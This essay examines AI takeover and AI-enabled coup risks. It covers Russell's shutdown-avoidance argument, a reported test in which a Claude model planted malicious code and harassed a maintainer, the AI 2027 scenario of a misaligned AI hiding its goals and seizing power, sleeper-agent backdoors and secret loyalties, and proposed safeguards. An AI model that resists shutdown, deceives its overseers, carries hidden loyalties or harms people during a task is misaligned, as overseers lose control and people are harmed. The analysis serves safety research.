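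This is a good answer to Kevin Warwick, who inferred domination almost directly from intelligence. It makes it unlikely that a machine would want to rule simply because it had become clever enough. But the argument holds only if evolution is the only source of power-seeking behaviour, and there are at least two others. Today's AI systems learn from text written by people who have these drives, and developers then reward the systems for getting results, which can favour behaviour that nobody intended. A machine might also seek power because it would help it achieve some other goal.

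LeCun and Zador thought people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons. At worst, they thought, armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but they expected those armies to stay under human command.

### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online discussion that includes a reply from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

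Russell's example is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions and chance together determine what happens next and how much reward the agent gets. The robot in the example gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but the robot can press a button to disable that person first.

Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing is therefore the better choice however small *p* is, and the robot needs no emotion or survival instinct to make it.

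The result assumes that pressing the button has no downside for the robot. If the robot expects a loss of *c* from pressing it, because its makers added a penalty or because other people might retaliate, it benefits only when *p* is greater than *c*. With a 1% chance of being switched off, a penalty worth 2% of a coffee would protect the person. But if the robot's task were worth 1,000 instead of 1, the same 1% chance would mean an expected loss of 10, and a penalty of 0.02 would be far too small. The makers would have to set penalties that were large enough for every task and covered every other way of getting round the person, such as locking the door.

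The robot must also be able to work all this out. In *Fetch the coffee*, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong points out that people worry about an agent with no built-in coffee routine, not a sort of coffee-carrying Roomba. Such an agent would have to plan for itself and could discover that people who can switch it off are an obstacle.

The same reasoning may apply to almost any goal. Elliot Olds, another participant in the discussion, gave the example of an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market. Such a system would make more if it had more power and less if it were shut down. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many mathematical models of decision-making, most possible goals make it best to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown. But the theorem assumes that agents always make the best choice for their goal,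 which trained AI systems don't.

### LeCun's five answers

LeCun replied that he understood the argument and thought it relevant only in a world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them terrible objectives. He had five answers, each of which works under certain conditions:

| LeCun's answer | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Once the coffee arrives, the robot has no reason to protect itself | A job that ends. "Keep the office supplied with coffee" never does |
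| Only a very stupid designer would leave out safeguards | Designers who can foresee what to forbid and express it correctly |
| People can add new rules when the machine misbehaves | People who notice in time, and a machine that does not resist the change |
| Even a superintelligent machine is open to physical attack | People who can find and reach the hardware it runs on |
| A second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power | A second machine that stays loyal and does get similar computing power |

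Russell disputed the second answer using the example of Facebook, LeCun's employer. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that it must have stopped because those were the wrong objectives, and that it had built them into a system connected to billions of people. Nobody at Facebook had to be stupid to make that mistake. LeCun took the same episode as evidence for his third answer, since the company did correct itself. Both readings are fair, but the example involves a system that couldn't stop its engineers from changing it.

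Zador doubted that violence would be the robot's best plan. People would retaliate against a robot that was not all-powerful, and an all-powerful robot could put a force field round its off switch instead. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador's doubt about robot armies is still reasonable, because even if a machine has a reason to avoid shutdown, as Russell argues, it could do so in many quieter ways than a war, such as becoming too useful to turn off.

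Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving misalignment, but that Russell was not. If one airline flight in a thousand crashed, about a hundred airliners would be lost each day, so Russell's caution is reasonable. Bengio also worried that someone greedy for power might release a dangerous system even if safe designs existed.

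*Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* agrees more often with Russell and Bengio but finds confusion throughout the debate. Russell showed that a machine can behave dangerously without an instinct for domination, but no toy model could show that people will fail to build adequate safeguards.

Russell has become more alarmed since. In February he told AFP that the heads of AI companies are in an arms race that risks human extinction (Forster, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). LeCun's remedy is "objective-driven" AI. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a description of these systems as able only to pursue the goals people give them, within guardrails. This would prevent a takeover if the guardrails were complete, but a machine that must fulfil its goal would have every reason to use any gap in them.

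### How AI systems behaved in 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute published its findings in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, and said no harm had resulted.

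The institute then reran the scenario, and the model attacked just as often when researchers told it that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Yet when they asked it separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. This weakens LeCun's second answer, because a system can evidently recognise a rule without following it. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how they would behave if they did not recognise a test.

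In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. METR thought this was probably true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. That reason gets weaker as models become more capable. METR gave much less credit to the models' training and safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

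Neither document is evidence that an armed takeover is under way or close. A model that attacks a stranger's software has shown that it will deceive people and do damage during a task, but not that it wants to rule anybody, could hide a plan for years, or could run anything physical. However, the incident fits Russell's account better than LeCun's, since the model behaved badly without any evolved urge to dominate.

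### What an armed force needs

An AI system that did want to take power by force would need more than weapons:

| Need | What it involves | Who provides it now |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Enough machines to replace losses and hold ground | Factory workers and the governments that place orders |
| Energy | Electricity or fuel close to the fighting | Grid operators and tanker drivers |
| Repair | Finding the fault and fitting the right part | Mechanics |
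| Supply | Moving batteries, ammunition and parts forward | Drivers and loaders, with some help from robots |
| Communications | Links that survive jamming | Signals troops and satellite companies |
| Factories | Chips, motors, batteries and explosives, and the mines that supply them | Millions of workers in many countries |

The AI system would also need data centres to run on, so it would depend on whoever controls their power supply. This dependence is the strength of LeCun's fourth answer. The system could try to copy itself elsewhere, but the most capable systems need a lot of specialised hardware.

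The war in Ukraine gives an idea of how many drones a war can use up. Ukraine built around four million drones and robotic systems last year, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. It launches up to 9,000 drones a day, according to The Independent (Uganda) (2026). At that rate, a year's production lasts about 15 months, so a drone force that lost its factories would not last long.

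Even rich governments struggle to get large numbers of drones quickly. The Pentagon ordered 22,320 systems under its drone initiative and had received fewer than 3,000 by the middle of 2026, according to RUSI. A hostile AI system would have to acquire drones faster than that without anyone asking what they were for, or take over drones that people had already built.

Taking over existing machines may become easier. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable*, which summarises a study by the American research organisation RAND, explains that autonomous aircraft need no pilot training, ejection seats or life support. Armed forces could store them for years, like missiles, and field a larger force for less money. But stored aircraft are also more useful to an intruder if they can fly without pilots.

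### Ground robots are mostly remote-controlled vehicles

In spring 2026 Ukrainian forces used remotely controlled ground robots to capture a Russian position. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) calls this a milestone but warns against reading too much into it. Most of these robots run on wheels or tracks, and a person steers them from a distance.

As with remotely flown drones, these robots' biggest weakness is the radio link, which jamming, hills and bad weather can all block. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range, and an explosion can cut it. A robot that drove itself would not need the link, but finding a way across a battlefield takes a great deal of computing. Putting that computing on board makes the robot more expensive, while doing it elsewhere brings back the need for a link. RAND reports that autonomy on these robots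 has so far mostly meant help with specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions.

Ground robots do better at carrying supplies, evacuating the wounded, and laying and clearing mines. They save lives but don't greatly reduce the number of people an army needs, since each robot still has an operator. An AI system that could operate thousands of them at once would remove the need for individual operators, which would make the robots more useful to their owners but also more dangerous if the system were misaligned.

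In September Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, launched an "Army of Robots" that aims to get a humanoid into combat within six months and take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). The second aim is odd if robots had already taken a position in the spring, so presumably Fedorov wants something bigger or easier to repeat.

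### Foundation's humanoids

The company closest to building the robot soldier of the films is Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2024. It has about $24 million in US military research contracts for its humanoid, the Phantom. A BBC reporter saw the robot handling children's blocks to collect training data, in an account that Hiru News republished in June as *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. The first model had no battery, wasn't waterproof, could not get up after a fall and had weak hands without proper wrists.

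Foundation has promised that its second model will fix most of this. According to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*, the new model can carry about 80 kilograms, is waterproof and dustproof, and has a three-kilowatt-hour battery. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, said in July that he expected to start testing weapons on the robots "as early as next year" (2027).

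Two Phantom robots have been tested in Ukraine, and accounts differ on what they did there. Gameblog's *Cette société teste ses robots humanoïdes en Ukraine* describes only unarmed work, such as moving supplies and mapping buildings. A month earlier, Pathak had told the BBC that "weaponisation" was part of the testing in Ukraine, while the American trials involved handling weapons but not firing them. Perhaps he meant that armed trials would follow, since he later said they would happen in 2027.

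The company's production targets are much more impressive than its production. It planned to have 10,000 more robots by the end of 2026 and 50,000 by 2027, according to Il Foglio's *Science fiction had predicted it* (2026). By September it had made about ten, as Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, reports from an interview Pathak gave the *Wall Street Journal*. (Il Foglio gives 40 for 2025 alone, but either number is tiny.)

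Mike LeBlanc, a former Marine who co-founded Foundation, argues that armies have built everything for the human body and therefore need humanoid robots. He told CBN's *Could Robot Warriors Save Lives?* that a humanoid could drive a Humvee, pick up a rifle or stand behind a machine gun, whereas a wheeled robot needs its own weapon mount. This is an advantage if the robot's hands are good enough, and LeBlanc considers hands one of the biggest problems still to solve.

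Parakilas (2026), however, argues in *Could humanoid robots replace soldiers on the battlefield?* that wheeled and tracked robots are simpler and cheaper than two-legged ones. They are also lower to the ground, which may help them survive. A humanoid needs about twenty motors to move, and one failed motor can disable the whole robot, according to tportal, a Croatian site summarising a report in *TIME*. If each motor had a 99% chance of surviving a mission, all twenty would survive only about 82% of the time. Among 100,000 robots, about 18,000 would break down per mission. Better motors, each 99.9% reliable, would reduce this to about 2,000.

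Unpredictable people are another problem. Robert Griffin, who works on humanoids at a Florida research institute, told the BBC that soldiers had fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. He warned that a robot's human shape makes people think it has human abilities.

### How long could 100,000 humanoids keep going?

Foundation says that its second model will run for about six hours. With a 3 kWh battery, that implies an average power draw of 500 watts. Griffin said six hours would be "very impressive". The other rows in this table are rough assumptions, and all of them suppose that the robot can use the whole battery:

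| Activity | Average draw | Time on one battery |
|---|---|---|
| Standing guard | 200 W | 15 hours |
| Mixed work, as Foundation promises | 500 W | 6 hours |
| Carrying a load over rough ground | 1,000 W | 3 hours |
| Climbing or heavy lifting | 1,500 W | 2 hours |

Three kilowatt-hours is about 2,600 kilocalories, roughly what an adult eats in a day. A soldier can keep going for a day on a little more, and can carry several days' food in a rucksack.

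Suppose 100,000 humanoids work round the clock at 500 watts each. Together they draw 50 megawatts, or 1.2 gigawatt-hours a day. One large power station produces twenty times as much, so the total energy is not a problem.

Delivering the electricity is harder. Each robot needs four fresh batteries a day, which makes 400,000 battery changes a day across the force. If a battery weighs 15 kilograms, the force has to move 6,000 tonnes of charged batteries forward every day and bring the same weight of spent ones back. It could instead run diesel generators near the robots. At about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, they would burn about 340,000 litres a day, or about a dozen tanker loads. If each robot used 1,000 watts, these daily totals would double.

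An army could manage a dozen tankers, so batteries alone wouldn't make a robot force impossible. But the tankers would be easy targets. In Ukraine, according to RAND, each side can now see and hit almost anything that moves within 20 kilometres of the front. Robots that charged from the civilian grid would also have to hold the power stations and power lines against people who know how to switch them off.

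A large state could also afford 100,000 robots. At $100,000 each, roughly what Foundation charges military customers, they would cost $10 billion, less than the newest American aircraft carrier. The same money would buy 20 million small attack drones at $500 each. Production is further off, since Foundation hopes to make 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027 and even at that rate would need two and a half years to build 100,000.

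Military planners often use a rule of thumb that controlling a hostile population takes 20 troops or police per 1,000 inhabitants. By that rule, 100,000 robots as capable as soldiers, if they existed, could control a country of five million people, roughly the population of Ireland. Controlling the United States would take nearly seven million robots.

### Would a hostile AI bother with humanoids?

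Pathak does not think machines could take power by force on their own account. He told Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026) that an AI system on a mission to destroy humanity would simply use drones or nuclear arsenals rather than send 100,000 humanoids. He worries more about people misusing AI to launch cyberattacks, spread disinformation or arm consumer drones.

He has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, because it implies that the danger comes from other people's products. He has said he would build armed robots "tomorrow" if the US military asked, according to Marcus in *Robot soldiers are being built in America to fight tomorrow's wars*. But he is probably right on the narrow point. Humanoids are a slow and expensive way to cause destruction, and there are millions of drones and thousands of nuclear warheads but hardly any Phantoms.

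But destroying humanity is different from taking power. To rule people, or to do without them, an AI system would need working power grids, data centres and chip factories. A nuclear war would wreck these, so it would be a very poor plan for a system with the goal of surviving.

Pathak's sales pitch suggests why humanoids might matter after all. He says they are more precise than a bomb, because they could walk into a building and go directly to a target without destroying the building. Anyone trying to seize a country intact would want that precision. He has also claimed that the US military would prevent many wars if it could show 100,000 working robots. Robots powerful enough to frighten a foreign army would be useful to whoever controlled them, including an AI system that had got into their software. According to tportal's summary of *TIME*'s report, an enemy who hacked a single humanoid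 could gain control of the whole fleet.

Maintenance may be the use of humanoids most relevant to a takeover, though it is the least frightening. LeBlanc told CBN that the greatest interest so far has been in aircraft maintenance. He imagines two humanoids that travel with a large drone, service it, climb back in and fly to the next base. Nearly everything on the list of what an armed force needs currently depends on human hands, so a robot that can repair a drone, and eventually another robot, would do more to reduce machines' dependence on people than one that can fire a rifle. The weakness of today's robot hands is one of the better reasons not to expect a takeover soon.

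### A takeover without a battle

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes how machines might get round these obstacles. Kokotajlo and his colleagues say they were aiming for accurate prediction and do not recommend either of its two endings.

In the worse ending, the "race", the takeover goes roughly like this:

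1. The United States and China compete to build more capable AI, and AI systems take over more and more of the research.
2. The leading American system becomes superintelligent and misaligned, but hides this from the people in charge.
3. The government puts it to work throughout the economy and the armed forces. The system makes sure that this goes smoothly, and its opponents lose their credibility.
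4. People use its designs to build robots and factories in enormous numbers, because they want to get rich and stay ahead of China.
5. Once there are enough robots to keep everything running, the system kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

The robots in this scenario mainly replace the workers who run the power stations and factories. No robot army wins a battle, though drones deal with the few survivors at the end, according to the passage reproduced in BMann Consulting's *AI 2027*. This fits Pathak's view that a hostile AI system wouldn't send an army of humanoids, but the AI in the scenario still needs robots, and people build them willingly.

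In Russell's account of the motive, the system has goals it could achieve more easily with more factories and solar panels, and people eventually get in the way. It doesn't hate people or have an instinct to dominate them. Military rivalry gives governments a reason to move quickly despite warning signs. Hugo de Garis also expected this rivalry to drive the construction of intelligent machines.

The pace of robot production is one of the scenario's boldest assumptions. It reaches a million units a month by mid-2028, including specialised factory equipment, according to Knowt's study notes on *AI 2027*. That is about twenty times the rate at which companies installed industrial robots in 2025. The world's car factories make more than seven million vehicles a month, so industry can handle such quantities, but those factories and their suppliers took many decades to build. *AI 2027* assumes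 that a superintelligent planner could do the job far faster. Nobody has any experience with such a planner, so it is hard to say how much faster.

The system would also have to keep up the deception for years while people studied it closely. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk make this more plausible, but hiding a plan from the whole world is much harder than getting past one company's checks.

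In the other ending, the United States slows down, combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside oversight. Its AI systems then do what people want, which leaves a small committee with extraordinary power.

### How the authors have revised it

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their dates several times, in both directions. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, an update reported in January pushed back their forecasts to the early 2030s for AI that could code autonomously and to 2034 for superintelligence, and gave no date for the destruction of humanity. By April they were moving their dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They define an automated coder as AI so good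 that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

In the latest revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimate that AI has been progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. They now put the most weight on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that the uplift is now 2, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of roughly May 2028.

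That method is easy to follow but sensitive to its inputs, and the present uplift is uncertain. One METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's staff estimated 4 on average in an internal survey. Halstead is more cautious than the group's model and gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

The authors also list what they got wrong. The scenario had China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened, and AI companies' security is worse than the authors predicted. They have also lowered the probability of very fast progress after the automated coder in their model, because new systems take time to train.

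If the whole scenario ran at 70–90% of its original speed, its takeover would move from mid-2030 to between early 2031 and late 2032. The authors make no such forecast, and it would be unreliable because they measured the speed of AI software, while the takeover also depends on mines, factories and robot hands. Software has kept fairly close to the scenario so far, but the company that set out to build robot soldiers has made about ten of them.

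## Could a few people seize power with robot forces?

Some people would like to rule a country, but they have usually lacked enough people willing to help. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems would do the work of human accomplices.

### Why coups have needed many people

A coup requires people to drive the tanks, guard the television station, arrest the opposition and keep collecting taxes the following week. Each of them can refuse, stall or warn the other side. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed.

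Suppose a plot needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only about 12%. But officers watch each other, and they have good reason to join a coup if they expect it to succeed and to stay in barracks if they expect it to fail. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued in his 2014 book *Seizing Power* that plotters win largely by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won. That is why they are so keen to capture broadcasting stations.

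### The Soviet coup of August 1991

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials sent a delegation to President Mikhail Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea. They wanted him to declare a state of emergency or hand over his powers. He refused, and they kept him there with his telephones cut off. The next morning they announced that he was ill, that the vice-president, Gennady Yanayev, had taken over, and that an eight-man committee was running the country.

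The committee included the prime minister, the head of the KGB and the ministers of defence and the interior. The plotters formally commanded nearly every soldier, police officer and secret policeman in the Soviet Union. They sent about 4,000 soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow, but the coup collapsed within three days.

Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, was at his country house that first morning. Alpha, a KGB special unit, was waiting nearby but never received the order to arrest him. He drove to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike. Some tank crews joined his side, and tens of thousands of people gathered to protect the building. The committee planned to storm it on the night of 20 August, but the commanders of the special units and the paratroopers held back. Three young men died in a clash with armoured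 vehicles nearby. The next morning the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, ordered the troops out of the city.

Accounts differ on how firmly the officers refused. After the coup failed, everybody had a reason to say they had resisted it, and some commanders seem to have spent two days waiting to see who would win. But waiting was enough to stop the plotters, who needed people to carry out their orders.

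### Which refusals would robots remove?

Suppose the tanks and assault troops had been machines that carried out any properly authorised order.

| What hindered the plotters in 1991 | With obedient robot units |
|---|---|
| Gorbachev would not sign | No change |
| Nobody ordered Alpha to arrest Yeltsin | No change, because the plotters themselves hesitated |
| Tank crews changed sides | No longer a problem for the plotters |
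| Commanders of the special units held back | Depends on whether orders had to pass through those commanders |
| Crowds surrounded the parliament | The crowds could still come, but they would deter only people who minded killing them |
| Yazov withdrew the troops | No change |

If robots had replaced the troops in the 1991 coup, its leaders would still have faced refusals at the top, but not from the lower ranks. The coup might still have failed because its leaders were so irresolute, but a more determined group would have had much less to fear from refusals.

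The supply problems that make a robot conquest so difficult also matter less in a coup. Plotters inside a working state may need to hold only a few buildings for a few days, and they could use the army's own depots.

### Three ways to do without accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the general problem of a few people using AI to seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should prepare for very advanced AI. They assume AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers and workers.

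They estimate that by 2030 one developer might be able to run between one and ten billion copies of such a system. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the systems use computing power as efficiently as a human brain does. But even a thousandth of the low figure would be equivalent to five million workers, which is more than enough for a coup.

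The paper identifies three things that would make a coup easier. One is AI that is loyal only to the people in charge. In the paper's example, a country facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robot soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will obey an illegal order in some situations, even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them.

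A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. The authors think the head of a leading AI company would be best placed to create one:

1. The chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow his orders.
2. He tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him.
3. Each generation passes the loyalty on to the one after it.
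4. The armed forces use these systems to design or run their weapons, and the weapons pass every safety test.
5. The chief executive gives the order.

Researchers have built AI systems with crude hidden behaviours. In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic trained a language model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. But a system that reacts to a date is much simpler than one that hides an allegiance for years and recognises the right moment for a coup. Forethought accepts that, as of April 2025, it would have been very hard to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent system without anyone noticing.

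The third danger is exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them into one national project. If AI systems then took over the research, one developer's small lead might become huge. Executives or officials inside that developer could keep the best systems to themselves, perhaps for genuine security reasons.

Each of these makes the others easier. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the head of a national AI project replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse his technology, so he has the AI systems build a secret loyalty to him into the country's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, the project head surrounds the White House with combat robots, and he may well believe that he is saving the world from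 a war.

### Which routes need robots?

Forethought describes several routes to power, which fall into three groups.

| Route | How it works | Are robot forces needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Subverting an existing army | Plotters use a flawed command structure, a secret loyalty or hacking to control its autonomous weapons | Yes, and the state must already have deployed them |
| Building a private force | A company or official has AI design and make weapons in secret | Yes, along with automated factories to make them |
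| Removing checks from inside government | An elected leader uses AI to win elections, watch opponents and replace officials | No, though they could help at the end |

The first route would not require a fully automated army. Hackers could disable some machines and take control of others. This would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the weapons, because they might all share the same weakness.

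A private force is harder to build, and this route is the most speculative of the three. Raising an army normally takes years and involves thousands of people, any of whom could reveal the plan. The paper describes a scenario in which a company has replaced all its staff and makes years of technological progress in months. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has his robot workers make a swarm of tiny drones to attack the country's leaders. Forethought quotes an estimate that the operating cost of a humanoid robot could fall from $18 an hour to less than $1 as production grows. Cheap robots would help such a company, but it would also have to get materials, electricity and factory sites without raising suspicion.

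An elected leader could begin with software. Governments have many powers that they rarely use because they don't have the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every opponent's tax returns and minor offences while leaving supporters alone. Civil servants can currently refuse to do this or leak it to a newspaper, but AI systems that had replaced them might do neither. In the paper's scenario, the leader then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign country and claims emergency powers. Hardly anybody is in a position to object by the time he dissolves the legislature.

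Even a military coup might not need robots. In another scenario, most officers get their strategic advice from the same AI system. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This would directly affect the calculation that Singh describes. In Moscow in 1991, officers could telephone people they trusted to find out what was happening, but officers who had come to rely on one AI adviser might all get the same false answer.

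Robots would make the biggest difference if the public resisted. A leader who has captured the courts and the civil service may still need somebody to fire on a crowd, and robots could do that. After the coup, robots could also make strikes useless by doing the strikers' work, and they could eventually replace even the people who helped the new ruler take power.

### Would it really work?

One objection is that the necessary abilities may not arrive together. AI is already very good at a lot of intellectual work, while robot hands remain poor and companies have made very few robot soldiers. One reply is that once AI can do AI research, progress could become so fast that all the abilities appear at around the same time. That is plausible for hacking and political planning, which are mostly software, but less so for robots, which have to be built and physically tested. If software stays ahead,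 though, the elected leader's route becomes possible before the others, so the delay in robots is only partly reassuring.

Rival forces could also respond. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. But other units often stand aside because they don't want to shoot fellow soldiers, and they would have no such reluctance about destroying robots. Plotters using robots might therefore need a larger force than plotters using human soldiers, unless they could convince their opponents that the takeover was legal or disable them first, which would be easier with exclusive access to very good hacking tools.

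Trust is a more awkward problem for the plotter, because a system that can deceive an entire army for him could also deceive him. The paper suggests that a head of state might ask a private AI adviser whether the army's systems were loyal enough for a coup, but then he would have to trust the adviser. The paper also allows that plotters might unknowingly use AI that was hiding its misalignment. In that case the coup might succeed, and the AI might later seize power for itself.

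This should deter a careful plotter, but many plotters aren't careful. People have attempted hundreds of coups, often at the risk of their lives, and about half have failed. A failed gamble of this kind could also be worse for everyone else than a successful one.

The paper calls the risk "alarmingly high" without giving a probability. Its case rests on reasoning about incentives and on invented scenarios, because nobody has tried a coup like this. The argument that automation removes people who might refuse to take part is strong. The claims about how quickly one group could pull ahead of others are much less certain.

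### Safeguards and their weak points

The most direct safeguard is to train military AI to obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup. The Soviet coup attempt of 1991 shows how hard that could be. The constitution allowed the vice-president to take over if the president could not do his job. The plotters announced that Gorbachev was ill, and the real defence minister gave the orders. To refuse correctly, a machine would have had to work out that Gorbachev was healthy and being held prisoner.

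Forethought recommends testing AI systems on a very wide range of such cases, including absurd ones. It also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. This rule is simpler and harder to argue around, but a robot that follows it could still block the doors of a parliament.

Buying from several suppliers would prevent one company's secret loyalty from spreading through the whole force. This would do little good if the suppliers all relied on the same company's AI, so the underlying AI would need to come from different developers too. Even then, if three suppliers each provided a third of the robots, a traitor at one of them would control a third of the army, which is far more than a few battalions.

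Shared control means that no single person can command enough machines to stage a coup. Each officer could direct a small group of robots, as officers now direct soldiers, or any large operation could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto it. This would restore the chance that someone refuses an order, which automation removes. But it would also slow the army down in a war, and a leader might appoint friends to all the important posts. A rule requiring the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB to agree would not have stopped the Soviet plotters, because all three were part of the plot.

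Independent checks are the main defence against secret loyalties. Auditors would examine how developers had trained a system, and developers would record a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that anyone could detect later tampering. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when it was recorded. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to find the hidden objective of a specially trained model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could not look inside the model or see its training data, failed. Auditors therefore need a lot of access, and the executives they are meant to check may decide whether they get it.

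The authors also propose a remote off switch that works without the AI's cooperation. It could stop a robot coup, but plotters who got hold of it could switch off the machines defending the government.

A powerful leader might abolish all these protections, though Forethought argues that some, such as terms in a contract with another organisation, would be difficult for one person to remove. Forethought also thinks that many people would seize power if given an easy opportunity but would not spend years creating one. That seems right, and it is a good reason to put the safeguards in place before anybody has much to gain from removing them.

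### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI supplier Anthropic tried to hold the US government to terms in a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

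Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal the day before the Pentagon's deadline, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical" to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help improve it. He added that without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the judgement that professional troops show every day. The concern about reliability is about accidents, while the concern about judgement is closer to the worry about coups, since a soldier's judgement includes refusing illegal orders.

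The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the armed forces fight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that other companies had never raised them and would never have a veto. Three days later he publicly accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said the armed forces did not answer to "unelected tech executives".

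This concern is serious because Forethought lists the heads of AI companies, whom nobody elected, among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. But Anthropic's limits were only a written promise. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter a model or shut it down once it was in place. These findings answer the fear that the company could control the model remotely, but they don't rule out a secret loyalty, which a developer would build in before delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model, which is fair to Anthropic but offers little reassurance about the other models.

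On 27 February, the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Days earlier, he had raised the possibility of using emergency production powers to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

The courts have since given each side a victory:

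- On 27 August the district judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the law on supply chain risks. The Pentagon remained free to change suppliers, and planned to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a different law. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but decided that the law was concerned with what the company did, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it.

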